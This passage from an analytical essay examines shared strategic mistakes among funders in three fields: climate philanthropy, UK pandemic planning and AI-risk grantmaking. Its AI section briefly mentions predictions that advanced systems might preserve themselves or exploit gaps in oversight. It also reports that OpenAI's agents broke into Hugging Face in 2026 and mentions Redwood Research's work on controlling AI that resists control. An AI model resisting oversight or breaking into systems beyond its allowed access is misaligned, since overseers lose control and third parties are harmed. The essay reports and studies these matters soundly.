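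Supporters of the bill disagreed. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the coalition, suggested that a loss can come from poor execution rather than a bad plan. Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, insisted that 51 senators would have voted for the bill. On that view, President Obama could have pushed Congress to use a procedure that needs only a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes needed to stop opponents from blocking it.

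Skocpol answered both Romm and Pooley in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*. More than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out the simple-majority procedure for climate legislation. The vote is strong evidence against Romm's version but weaker evidence against Pooley's, because better execution might have won over some of those Democrats.

The recession is a rival explanation. In *Climate Shift*, Nisbet pointed out that public concern about climate change peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest for a decade, and fell as unemployment rose. Economists comparing states and counties had found the same link. This explanation and Skocpol's may both be right, since a campaign with committed local supporters is better able to withstand a fall in public concern.

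It is also unclear which side had more money. Nisbet estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, against $259 million for conservative groups and industry associations. Those totals are rough because he assumed, for many groups, that half or 80% of some part of their budget went to climate. Only 19% of the environmental groups' spending was free of legal restrictions on lobbying, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents'. By those shares, environmental groups had roughly $75 million in unrestricted money and their opponents had $170 million.

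Several later works that repeat Skocpol's diagnosis add less support than they appear to. Luers (2013) linked the failure partly to philanthropy's focus on policy and technical work. For the claim that advocates had not engaged the public, Luers cited Skocpol's report and a study by the journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley. *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming*, from the Scholars Strategy Network, noted that the Rockefeller Family Fund had commissioned both. Counting Luers and the two studies as three separate findings would repeat the error that Enke and Zimmermann saw in their experiments.

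### A shared mistake or a lost bet

Supporting cap and trade in 2007 was a reasonable bet given the evidence available at the time. Public concern was at its peak, Congress was considering several climate bills, and few people expected a deep recession. A law covering the whole economy would have been valuable enough to justify 11% of the budget even with a modest chance of passing.

The foundations' strategy for passing the law is harder to defend. Suppose a law needs both a deal among insiders, which has an 80% chance, and enough public pressure on wavering senators, which has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the law has a 16% chance of passing. Raising the chance of a deal by ten percentage points lifts that to 18%, while raising the chance of enough public pressure by the same amount lifts it to 24%. Public pressure would then be the better investment unless that increase cost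 more than four times as much. These numbers are invented, but a foundation that believed the law was sure to pass eventually would have had little reason to look for the condition least likely to be met.

Several critics cited in Nisbet's 2018 review warned between 2002 and 2005 that the Energy Foundation and its allies were building a movement of polite reformers, who would be unable to beat the fossil fuel industry over a federal law. But the evidence was mixed. In 2007 Delfin and Tang analysed grants from the Energy Foundation, Packard, Hewlett and others, and found that the money went to local activists as well as national centrist groups. A foundation officer could have read that study and concluded that the critics were exaggerating. Large funders also always have critics, some of whom will be right by luck.

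The April 2009 vote was clearer evidence, and it came 16 months before the effort failed. It was too late to influence the 2007 plan, but it gave the foundations a reason to reconsider during the campaign.

Some funders have since admitted errors. Kramer said in Devex's *Hewlett Foundation's outgoing chief reflects on social justice legacy* that ClimateWorks began by assuming that governments were ready to act and only needed technical help. Justin Guay, a climate programme officer at Packard, went further in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018), calling the funders "too technocratic, too top down, and, quite frankly, politically naïve". The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which was not one of the plan's sponsors, reviewed its programme after 2010 and listed "less groupthink around policy options" among the needs for its next phase.

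Such admissions deserve some weight because foundations gain little from making them, but hindsight also influences them. If a few more senators had been persuaded, the same people might have praised the strategy for its discipline.

On balance, the foundations' bet on cap and trade was defensible, but they probably made a shared mistake by treating its passage as almost certain and spending so little on other approaches. The judgment about the mistake is less certain, because nobody knows whether a few tens of millions of dollars for local organising would have changed any votes.

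### After the defeat

Hewlett and Packard commissioned a 64-page case study of ClimateWorks' early years. It found that the organisation had failed to attract other funders and was not receptive enough to feedback. Gayle Peterson, its author, later called the original ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust", though it had also contributed to real cuts in emissions. The case study was private at first, so few outsiders could learn from it and other donors could repeat the same mistakes. According to the Chronicle article, it became public only when WikiLeaks released the hacked emails of a ClimateWorks board member, and it was still missing from the organisation's website in 2018.

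Nisbet's 2018 review covers 2,502 grants, worth $557 million, that 19 foundations made for work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. The funders had moved towards local projects, adaptation and low-income communities. They had almost abandoned carbon pricing, giving only about $740,000 to promote carbon taxes or cap and trade. Many foundations made this large shift at the same time, although it may have been sensible while Republicans controlled the House.

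Other habits lasted longer. Critics had urged foundations to fund public mobilisation, and it received $23 million, but about $18 million of that came from two foundations' grants to the Nature Conservancy and the Partnership Project, both national organisations. Renewable energy and efficiency still took about a quarter of all the money. Gunther (2018) stressed in *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change* that none of the grants supported promoting nuclear energy or reducing its cost, although many climate experts considered it vital. Foundations may have had good reasons to avoid nuclear power, such as its cost or the industry's ability to pay for its own advocacy, but it is still surprising that all 19 reached the same conclusion.

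Nisbet overstates how concentrated the grants were. He writes that the top 20 recipients received more than half of the money, but his table shows that they received $230 million, or 41%. The next five could have received at most $20 million, so the top 25 received no more than 45%, slightly less than the 49% that 25 organisations received between 2008 and 2010. The figures for the two periods cover different foundations, so this small decline is uncertain.

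Weighted by their budgets, the 19 climate foundations would count as about 11 independent judges if their errors were unrelated, but as only 2.4 if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, the value used in the earlier examples. By the same measure, the eleven AI safety funders of 2025 would count as fewer than two even with unrelated errors, because one of them supplied most of the money. Climate philanthropy therefore had more room for independent judgment than AI safety funding has had, but its foundations still left the same gaps.

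ClimateWorks responded by relying less on pooled judgment. From late 2012 its funders met at an informal Funders Table, which grew to include about 20 institutions. ClimateWorks turned to sharing data and helping funders learn from each other. Charlotte Pera, its chief executive, said the aim was not for everyone to have exactly the same vision.

Funders still shared some assumptions under the looser structure. They kept looking for the largest possible emissions cuts by 2030 until about 2017, when new arrivals at Hewlett asked what it would take to reach net zero by 2050. Kramer recalled that whole areas the funders had not been working on then came up, and ClimateWorks began to support removing carbon dioxide from the air. The shared deadline had apparently led them all to neglect work that would produce results later. One of the new arrivals, Jonathan Pershing, had been a scientific adviser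 to *Design to Win* ten years earlier, so the change may have come more from the new question than from new people.

Independence also has drawbacks. By 2018 some foundations were funding activists who wanted to defeat Republicans in elections, while others were courting conservatives, and the Chronicle article warned that the two groups were working at cross purposes. A mix of strategies protects donors against a shared mistake only if the strategies don't undo each other. Donors can hedge by funding both solar and nuclear research, but paying one group to win over conservative legislators and another to attack them may achieve less than either would alone.

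Critics doubt how much ClimateWorks has opened up. Edouard Morena, who has written a book on climate philanthropy, said in 2020 that it was still a closed network in which applicants had to be "validated by everyone". Kramer acknowledged the perception and said that funding for long-affiliated groups would end within a year or two. ClimateWorks' *Listening to lead* (2025) discussed the Center for Effective Philanthropy's anonymous mid-2024 survey of ClimateWorks grantees. Discussing this feedback publicly is better than keeping a case study private. But a survey of current grantees leaves out applicants whose ideas never fitted the strategy, who are the most likely to know what the strategy is missing.

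### What case histories cannot show

People usually write case histories because something went wrong. Suppose half of all collaboratives succeed, and researchers write about 40% of the failures but only 5% of the successes. Failures would then make up 89% of the published cases, and a reader might conclude that collaboratives rarely work. Funders also choose which cases to present. *Design to Win* listed only successful past grants, so readers could not tell from the list how often similar grants had failed.

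Many of the foundations that backed cap and trade could claim important victories elsewhere, using much the same methods. The Energy Foundation laid the groundwork for renewable energy policies that 29 states adopted, and ClimateWorks coordinated work to help developing countries replace polluting refrigerants. A history of either effort would make pooled judgment look far better than a history of cap and trade does.

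Nobody can observe what the same foundations would have done without a common plan. They might well have supported cap and trade anyway. California Environmental Associates noted that foundations had long been committed to carbon policy. Without coordination, they would still have read the same economists, spoken to the same environmental groups, and faced the same recession and Senate.

Foundations outside the alliance offer an imperfect comparison. Between 2011 and 2015, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund was the main supporter of the activist group 350.org among the 19 foundations, and the Schmidt Family Foundation backed smaller campaigning groups. Donors who stay out of a joint strategy may explore more widely, or donors with unusual views may decline to join. Nisbet chose eight of the 19 foundations partly for their distinctive approaches, so his sample probably makes outsiders look more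 adventurous than they were. Members of the alliance could diverge too, as Kresge did by becoming the leading funder of local adaptation.

Researchers could test this better with public grant records. They could measure how much the grantees of each pair of foundations overlapped before 2007 and after 2008, then compare the change between foundations that adopted *Design to Win* and those that did not. If overlap grew much more among the adopters, the plan probably made their choices more alike. Researchers would need several years of earlier data to check that overlap had previously been changing at a similar rate in both groups. Even a clear result would not show whether the shared strategy was better or worse than the ones it replaced.

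## Shared assumptions in pandemic preparedness

Donors who start from the same threat model can all make the same mistake, even if they don't share an adviser or see each other's grants. In pandemic preparedness, a threat model is a set of assumptions about what kind of germ to expect, how it will spread and whether anyone can stop it.

Suppose one foundation pays for drug research, another pays for vaccine research and a government buys medicines for hospitals. If all three expect influenza, they will pay for influenza drugs and vaccines, which do nothing against a coronavirus. A comparison of their spending would still suggest that they think independently, because no two of them fund the same thing.

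When each funder sensibly prepares for the most likely threat, the group can still be badly prepared. Suppose the next pandemic has a 60% chance of being influenza and a 40% chance of being something else. Suppose also that ten funders have $10 million each, and that the benefit of preparing for either threat grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so four times the money brings twice the benefit. If all ten choose influenza, the expected benefit is 0.6 × √100 = 6. If they move $31 million to other threats, the expected benefit rises by about 20%, to 0.6 × √69 + 0.4 × √31 ≈ 7.2.

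### Britain's influenza plan

The UK is the best-documented case, because a public inquiry could compel officials to testify and hand over documents. The money was the government's. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the inquiry's first, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The government's national risk assessments contained two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease, and only the influenza one was on the scale of a pandemic.

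| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 fell into the gap. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving it.

The scenario's small numbers came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that a similar outbreak was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department still based its scenario only on SARS. Planners could easily conclude from it that only influenza would spread far enough to need a pandemic plan.

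The only UK-wide pandemic strategy, published in 2011, also assumed that nobody could stop the disease from spreading. Its planners expected half the population to fall ill and 2.5% of those to die if there was no effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that means 837,500 deaths, and the strategy was mainly about coping with them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this focus was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus.

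Officials who think spread is inevitable have little reason to pay for mass testing and contact tracing. Britain had a separate programme that used both against small outbreaks of very dangerous diseases. But its four new treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total, and nobody had planned how to expand the system.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control their own health policy and could have planned differently. Scotland's risk assessment used the UK figures but replaced the population numbers with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the UK assessment, Northern Ireland applied the UK method, and all three adopted the 2011 strategy. The four governments therefore made little more than one independent judgment about what to prepare for. Mark Drakeford, then first minister of Wales, defended relying on the UK government for some purposes because it had greater expertise.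 This is the usual argument for deference, but relying on the UK left nobody in a position to notice the gap in planning.

### What ministers heard

Scientific advisers could have challenged these assumptions, but officials mostly asked them narrower questions. Wendy Barclay, a virologist in the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, told the inquiry that answering the health department's questions filled the group's agendas and left no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccine committee, said that as far as he knew the department had never asked the committee to consider other kinds of pandemic, though the committee had the expertise.

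Barclay also said she had assumed that other groups were discussing the matters hers left out. Each committee could answer its own questions well while none examined the overall plan. A single scientific group combines the advice during an emergency, but no one did so between emergencies.

The scientists disagreed about whether this was a fault. Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of the respiratory virus group, argued that a government committee should stick to the questions put to it. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, preferred to leave about a fifth of a committee's time for matters the government had not raised. Hallett sided with Whitty. Van-Tam's rule keeps committees useful to officials, but it also lets the officials' threat model limit what the experts can correct.

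Ministers usually received an agreed view. Whitty thought it unhelpful to make them choose between rival scientific opinions in the middle of a crisis. Hallett replied that they should hear about such disagreements in the years before one. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, said an amateur cannot sensibly overrule experts but can ask whether they have been answering the right questions.

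Nine witnesses and one professional institute blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Two witnesses, Jenny Harries (then head of the UK Health Security Agency) and the historian Claas Kirchhelle, rejected the idea. Hallett decided that groupthink was partly responsible, but noted that the word describes an outcome without explaining it. The number of witnesses who used it is weak evidence, because several had helped to run the system and people are more comfortable with a shared fault than with their own. The testimony about agendas is more useful because it shows how the narrowing happened, and minutes can confirm it.

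### What officials could have known

Much of the evidence against the plan was available before 2020. The World Health Organization listed two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, as research priorities in 2017. A year later it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown germ. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention, and repeated the point to officials twice in 2014.

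The clearest warning came from Exercise Alice in February 2016, which simulated a large MERS outbreak in England. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people the year before and agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials produced neither document. A briefing paper costs almost nothing, so failing to write one was a mistake given what people knew or could easily have found out.

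Other parts of the failure are visible only in hindsight. SARS had not spread widely through people without symptoms, and nobody could have known in advance that Covid-19 would. Two of the inquiry's experts said it would be unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown disease on this scale. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the risk assessments, said the office had too few staff to work through many scenarios. Hallett accepted that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable threat. Planners were right to rank it first, but they should not have left out every other kind of pandemic.

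A better threat model might not have been enough, because Britain wasn't ready for influenza either. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in October 2016, involved more than 950 people and showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, officials had only partly carried out eight of the exercise's recommendations and had not carried out about six others at all. They might have neglected a coronavirus plan in the same way. South Korea and Taiwan, which had learned from MERS and SARS, found and isolated early cases quickly, but they differ from Britain in too many other ways to show how many lives a similar system would have saved there.

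### Changes since the inquiry

In its response, the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations. Departments must now consider several scenarios for each risk, though the government kept the "reasonable worst case" as its benchmark for building general capabilities. It promised eight standing groups of outside experts who would set their own agendas, which directly addresses Barclay's complaint. It also endorsed red teams, but Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers had avoided creating the independent body that Hallett wanted most. All four governments in the UK rejected a single strategy for every kind of national emergency, calling it unwieldy.

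The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March. It aims to improve England's capabilities by 2030 and prepares for different scenarios, but does not set out who would do what in a pandemic. The health department has separately been working on response plans for each route by which a disease can spread, starting with the respiratory route. Planning by route is safer than planning around one virus, because planners don't have to guess which virus will come.

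Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, also departed from the old threat model. Its scenario used an enterovirus, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness*, a ministerial statement. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) adds that a system for tracking biological threats in real time is running, and that the new strategy is backed by around £1 billion. These are real changes, but this is mostly the government's own account of its progress. The full findings from Pegasus, due this winter, should show more clearly how much has improved.

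### The index that ranked Britain second

Before Covid-19, ministers could point to outside evidence that Britain was ready for a pandemic. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first out of 195 countries, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the UK second, with 77.9. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, though Hallett credits it to Harvard. The three organizations used public information to score each country on 140 questions about topics such as laboratories, emergency plans and the health system.

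Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation paid for the index. Their grant produced a measure of preparedness for many governments and donors to share, so a flaw in it could mislead all of them, even though the grant did not fund a wrong strategy.

Within months, researchers were checking the scores against Covid-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries up to July 2020 and found that those with better index scores tended to have more deaths per million, though the correlation was weak (0.31, accounting for about a tenth of the variation). The Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment that countries carry out with the WHO, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so a minister who checked one against the other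 would have been falsely reassured.

Jennifer Nuzzo, Jessica Bell and Elizabeth Cameron, who led work on the index, replied in *Suboptimal US Response to COVID-19 Despite Robust Capabilities and Resources* (2020) that a country can have strong capabilities and fail to use them. This is a fair defence of the index as a list of capabilities, but it is also a reason not to treat a high rank as a forecast. British officials had used such assessments in roughly that way when they assured Hancock that the UK was among the best-placed countries in the world.

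The early comparisons turned out to be misleading too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index scores and death rates in the larger European Union countries and the UK was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had vanished by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with better scores tended to have lower death rates. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed much of the early pattern to misclassified deaths, older populations and the earlier arrival of the virus in highly developed countries.

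Under-reporting matters because countries that score well also tend to record a larger share of their deaths. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, and one records 90% of the deaths and the other 40%, the first appears to have a death rate more than twice as high. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for under-reporting and then for age, while holding national income constant. The table shows how death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case differed for every 10% increase in its score.

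| Death rate used | Difference in deaths | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The fully corrected result barely favours the index. It describes an average across countries, so it is compatible with the United States ranking first and doing badly. Anyone who condemned the index in mid-2020 because of raw death counts was relying on poor data, though the problems with the data became clear only later. The danger of relying on the overall rank was visible from the start, because the same index ranked the United States 175th for access to healthcare.

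### Stockpiling Tamiflu

Governments that expected influenza needed something to give patients before a vaccine was ready, and many chose the antiviral drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu. The WHO's guidance in the 2000s encouraged countries to consider stockpiles, and some of the scientists who helped write it had done paid work for the manufacturers. The UK National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the Stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) put the UK's spending at £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on a similar drug, Relenza. The United States spent more than $1.3 billion on antivirals.

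Much of the confidence that Tamiflu prevented serious complications came from one article. Kaiser and colleagues (2003) pooled ten Roche-funded trials, eight of them unpublished, and reported far fewer chest infections and hospital admissions among people who took the drug. Expert bodies in different countries relied on the article, as did an early review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check most of the data. A health minister who consulted several of these bodies might have counted each one's support for the drug as a separate opinion, much like the participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments who heard one estimate through several messengers.

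Cochrane's reviewers spent years getting the full reports of Tamiflu trials. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson et al., 2014) used the reports of 20 trials and found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and made nausea and vomiting more common. It found no good evidence that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions, although people who took it as a preventive were about half as likely to develop influenza symptoms.

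The drug's defenders also had evidence. Muthuri and colleagues (2014) studied about 29,000 people in hospital during the 2009 influenza pandemic and found 19% lower odds of death among those who received this kind of drug. Dobson and colleagues (2015) reanalysed Roche's trials, counted only patients with confirmed influenza, and found 63% fewer hospital admissions among those who took the drug. Roche helped pay for both studies, and in the first, doctors chose whom to treat. Hanula and colleagues (2023) later combined 15 trials of outpatients with confirmed influenza and found no clear reduction in admissions, which supports Cochrane's position on admissions. These studies don't establish whether the drug saves the lives of people already severely ill.

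Stockpiling can be worthwhile even with that much doubt. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years. Suppose a pandemic would kill 100,000 people, far fewer than in their worst case, and the stockpile would prevent 1% of those deaths. It would then save about 260 lives on average for £424 million, or £1.6 million each, close to what British transport planners would spend to prevent a road death. If it prevented 5% of the deaths, each life saved would cost about £320,000.

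Buying some of the drug was therefore defensible. Buying so much without insisting on the data was a mistake that governments could have recognised at the time, since the 2003 article made clear that most of its trials were unpublished. As the largest customers, governments could have made the full reports a condition of sale. The contents of those reports became known only afterwards.

### Searching for new viruses

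Funders also disagree about whether to look for dangerous viruses in wildlife before they reach people. Supporters hope the search will show where to watch for outbreaks and give vaccine developers a head start. Critics answer that an accident while collecting or studying unknown viruses could start an outbreak, and that publishing which ones look dangerous could help someone who wanted to cause harm. They would rather spend the money on detecting new infections in people.

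The US Agency for International Development (USAID) took the supporters' side in 2021, when it launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to find up to 12,000 new viruses. Hallett cites an estimate that about 750,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds could infect people. Even full success would have covered only 1.6% of them, though a search aimed at the riskiest places could be more useful than that share suggests. USAID ended the programme early, in 2023, after safety objections from scientists and from officials elsewhere in the US government.

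The programme was funded by the government, and critics raised the safety objection early enough for USAID to consider it at the time. The cancellation doesn't prove the critics right, because the programme caused no known outbreak and didn't run long enough to give a useful warning. The dispute did at least give the people who controlled the budget two threat models to consider, which British ministers did not have.

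### Vaccines and CEPI

Coordination worked much better for vaccines. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, promising vaccines were unfinished because no company expected to profit from them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), started in January 2017, was meant to fix that. It pooled an initial $460 million from the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. A single foundation would have struggled to take even a few vaccines through human trials.

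CEPI drew on the WHO's list of priority diseases, which left out influenza because vaccines for it already existed. Its funders therefore shared a threat model, but it covered diseases that influenza-focused plans like Britain's had missed. CEPI chose MERS as one of its first targets and also funded methods that developers could adapt quickly to an unknown virus.

On 23 January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genome, CEPI announced support for three vaccines that used different techniques. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine that December because it caused false positive results in HIV tests, and Inovio's never reached wide use, but Moderna's became one of the main vaccines of the pandemic. CEPI had pooled its members' money but spread it across several techniques, so the effort did not depend on any one of them working.

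It is hard to say how much difference CEPI made. It paid to manufacture the first trial batch of Moderna's vaccine, but US government scientists were already developing the vaccine with the company and might have found the money elsewhere. Pfizer and BioNTech succeeded without CEPI's support, and the US government alone spent more than $10 billion on Covid-19 vaccines. Poor countries waited many months longer than rich ones for doses, despite CEPI's part in COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them. But CEPI's founders had put money into coronavirus vaccines three years before the pandemic, based on evidence also available to the officials who planned only for influenza.

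## Possible shared mistakes in funding work on AI risk

Nobody has held a public inquiry into AI risk funding, and the catastrophe that donors fear has not happened, so mistakes are harder to identify than in Britain's pandemic planning. A funding decision is a shared strategic mistake if it meets four conditions:

1. The donors' judgments had a common source, such as one adviser or one body of research.
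2. Many donors followed the resulting strategy.
3. People in the field already knew of a reasonable alternative.
4. Evidence that the donors had, or could easily have obtained, favoured the alternative.

Britain's influenza plan met all four conditions, since four governments relied on one risk assessment and never followed up the quarantine work that Exercise Alice had called for in 2016. The evidence is less clear for four much-discussed decisions about AI risk.

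| Decision | Common source | Many donors followed | Alternative known | Evidence favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding technical safety grants slowly, up to 2024 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Supporting AI companies | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Giving little to public campaigns | Partly | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Partly |

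### Slow growth in technical safety grants

Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and to check that they do. Coefficient Giving committed roughly $50 million to this research in 2024. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called that rate of spending "too slow" and said that Coefficient should have expanded earlier.

He gave two main reasons. Coefficient had trouble hiring, and its search for an outside senior specialist failed. It had also been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants, and was too slow to revise that opinion as AI models improved. Researchers had long predicted that advanced systems might try to preserve themselves or exploit gaps in human oversight. By 2024 they had models capable enough to test some of those predictions, so the same money could buy more useful research.

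Only the second reason is an error of judgment. A funder who values the work but can't find anyone to assess it needs more staff. Berger also admitted a failure that fits neither description. Coefficient had recognised early that AI models might be stolen, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for grants to prevent this.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a second group of grantmakers looking at the same field, paid for technical work before Coefficient Giving expanded its own funding for it. Coefficient later wrote that it was glad the fund had done so.

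It is much less clear that many donors made this mistake. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that Coefficient raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes. Dozens of them received Coefficient's recommendations for grants worth tens of millions of dollars, but nobody has published how much of that went to AI safety, or whether those donors neglected technical research too. The record therefore shows a mistake by one very large funder. Whether one funder or many made the mistake hardly mattered to a researcher looking for a grant in 2024, because few other funders could have made up the shortfall.

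Funding caught up quickly. In early 2025 Coefficient invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical work over a few months, nearly as much as it had committed in all of 2024. TNW reported that in November it awarded $36.6 million to a single group, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI models that might resist control. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate.

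Berger now says that Coefficient's early bets on AI have "aged really well" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That is consistent with his earlier admission, because a funder can enter a field before almost anyone else and still expand too slowly. Redwood's part in the investigation suggests that the research was worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of how much more Coefficient could usefully have spent in 2023, when there were fewer researchers to hire.

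### Ties with AI companies

Several early donors to AI safety also backed companies that build AI. In 2017 Coefficient recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then still purely a nonprofit, and Coefficient's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested in it. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round in 2022.

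A grant that comes with a board seat is very different from buying shares, but donors can justify both with the hope that people who worry about safety will do more good inside a leading AI company than outside it. The alternative was to fund only research and policy work independent of the companies. Critics argue that the donors' money and reputation helped start the race the donors feared. Supporters reply that others would have built the same systems with less care.

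The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the donors. If OpenAI and Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, the donors gained some influence with little harm to safety. If the early support was decisive, they may have made the danger arrive sooner. Nobody can know what would have happened if they had refused, so it remains unclear whether the fourth condition is met. It is also uncertain whether their decisions had a common source. The donors belonged to the same small circle and had read much of the same work, but there is no public evidence that one adviser recommended all these deals.

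The personal ties have grown since then. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company, where he led the latest revision of its safety policy, Transformer reported. Joe Carlsmith, who had led the Coefficient team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that his team wanted sceptical outsiders to be able to follow Coefficient's reasoning about AI and either accept it or say where it went wrong. Publishing the reasoning makes errors easier to catch if enough readers check the arguments instead of adopting the conclusions.

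Those involved have responded to the charge of bias. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocates would tend to lower the value of his family's shares. He added that he didn't expect this to reassure everyone. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would immediately give away any shares it receives from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies. This stops Coefficient from profiting when those companies do well, but a policy on shares can't address bias that comes from marriages, friendships and ties to former colleagues.

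### Money for public campaigns

Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI. She has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. Elmore has an interest in the matter because her group would have received the money.

Another explanation is that Good Ventures is a private foundation, and American law penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying. Grantmakers may also believe that loud campaigns backfire, and Berger offered some evidence for that view. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required risk assessments, but the governor vetoed it. An organised lobby against AI safety rules had appeared, and it was stronger than Berger had predicted. He wondered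 whether advocates had overstepped, and thought the bill's original version had provoked some thoughtful opponents.

The same events can support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the bill failed because the companies could lobby the governor while its supporters had too few voters behind them. Theda Skocpol made a similar criticism of the American cap-and-trade campaign. We can't tell from one veto which explanation is right. A donor could have learned more by paying for local campaigns in a few randomly chosen legislative districts and comparing the legislators' votes with those in similar districts. Twenty campaigns at perhaps $100,000 each would have cost $2 million, or 4% of what Coefficient spent on technical research in 2024.

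The companies' wealth does pay for some political work. By March 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, and its employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates, according to Transformer. But a donor can support rules that Anthropic could accept and still refuse to fund a campaign to stop the company's main business. Karnofsky has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Transformer expected little Anthropic money to reach PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups.

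Mass campaigning was a well-known alternative, and most large funders do seem to have favoured research and policy analysis over it, although no published breakdown shows by how much. It is still an open question whether they were wrong. Elmore's accusation is about motive, which would be hard to prove and is partly beside the point, because grantmakers can be right or wrong to reject a proposal whatever their motives.

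### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Its leaders felt overextended and wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and had time to follow. According to the announcement, Good Ventures, not Coefficient's staff, made the decision, which did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

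Neither organisation published a list. Commenters on Berger's *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024) named wild animal welfare, the welfare of farmed insects and shrimp, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that he had gone along for years with recommendations that did not convince him: "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much." He did not trust Coefficient's judgment enough to take responsibility for everything it proposed. He also feared that grants for digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious robots.

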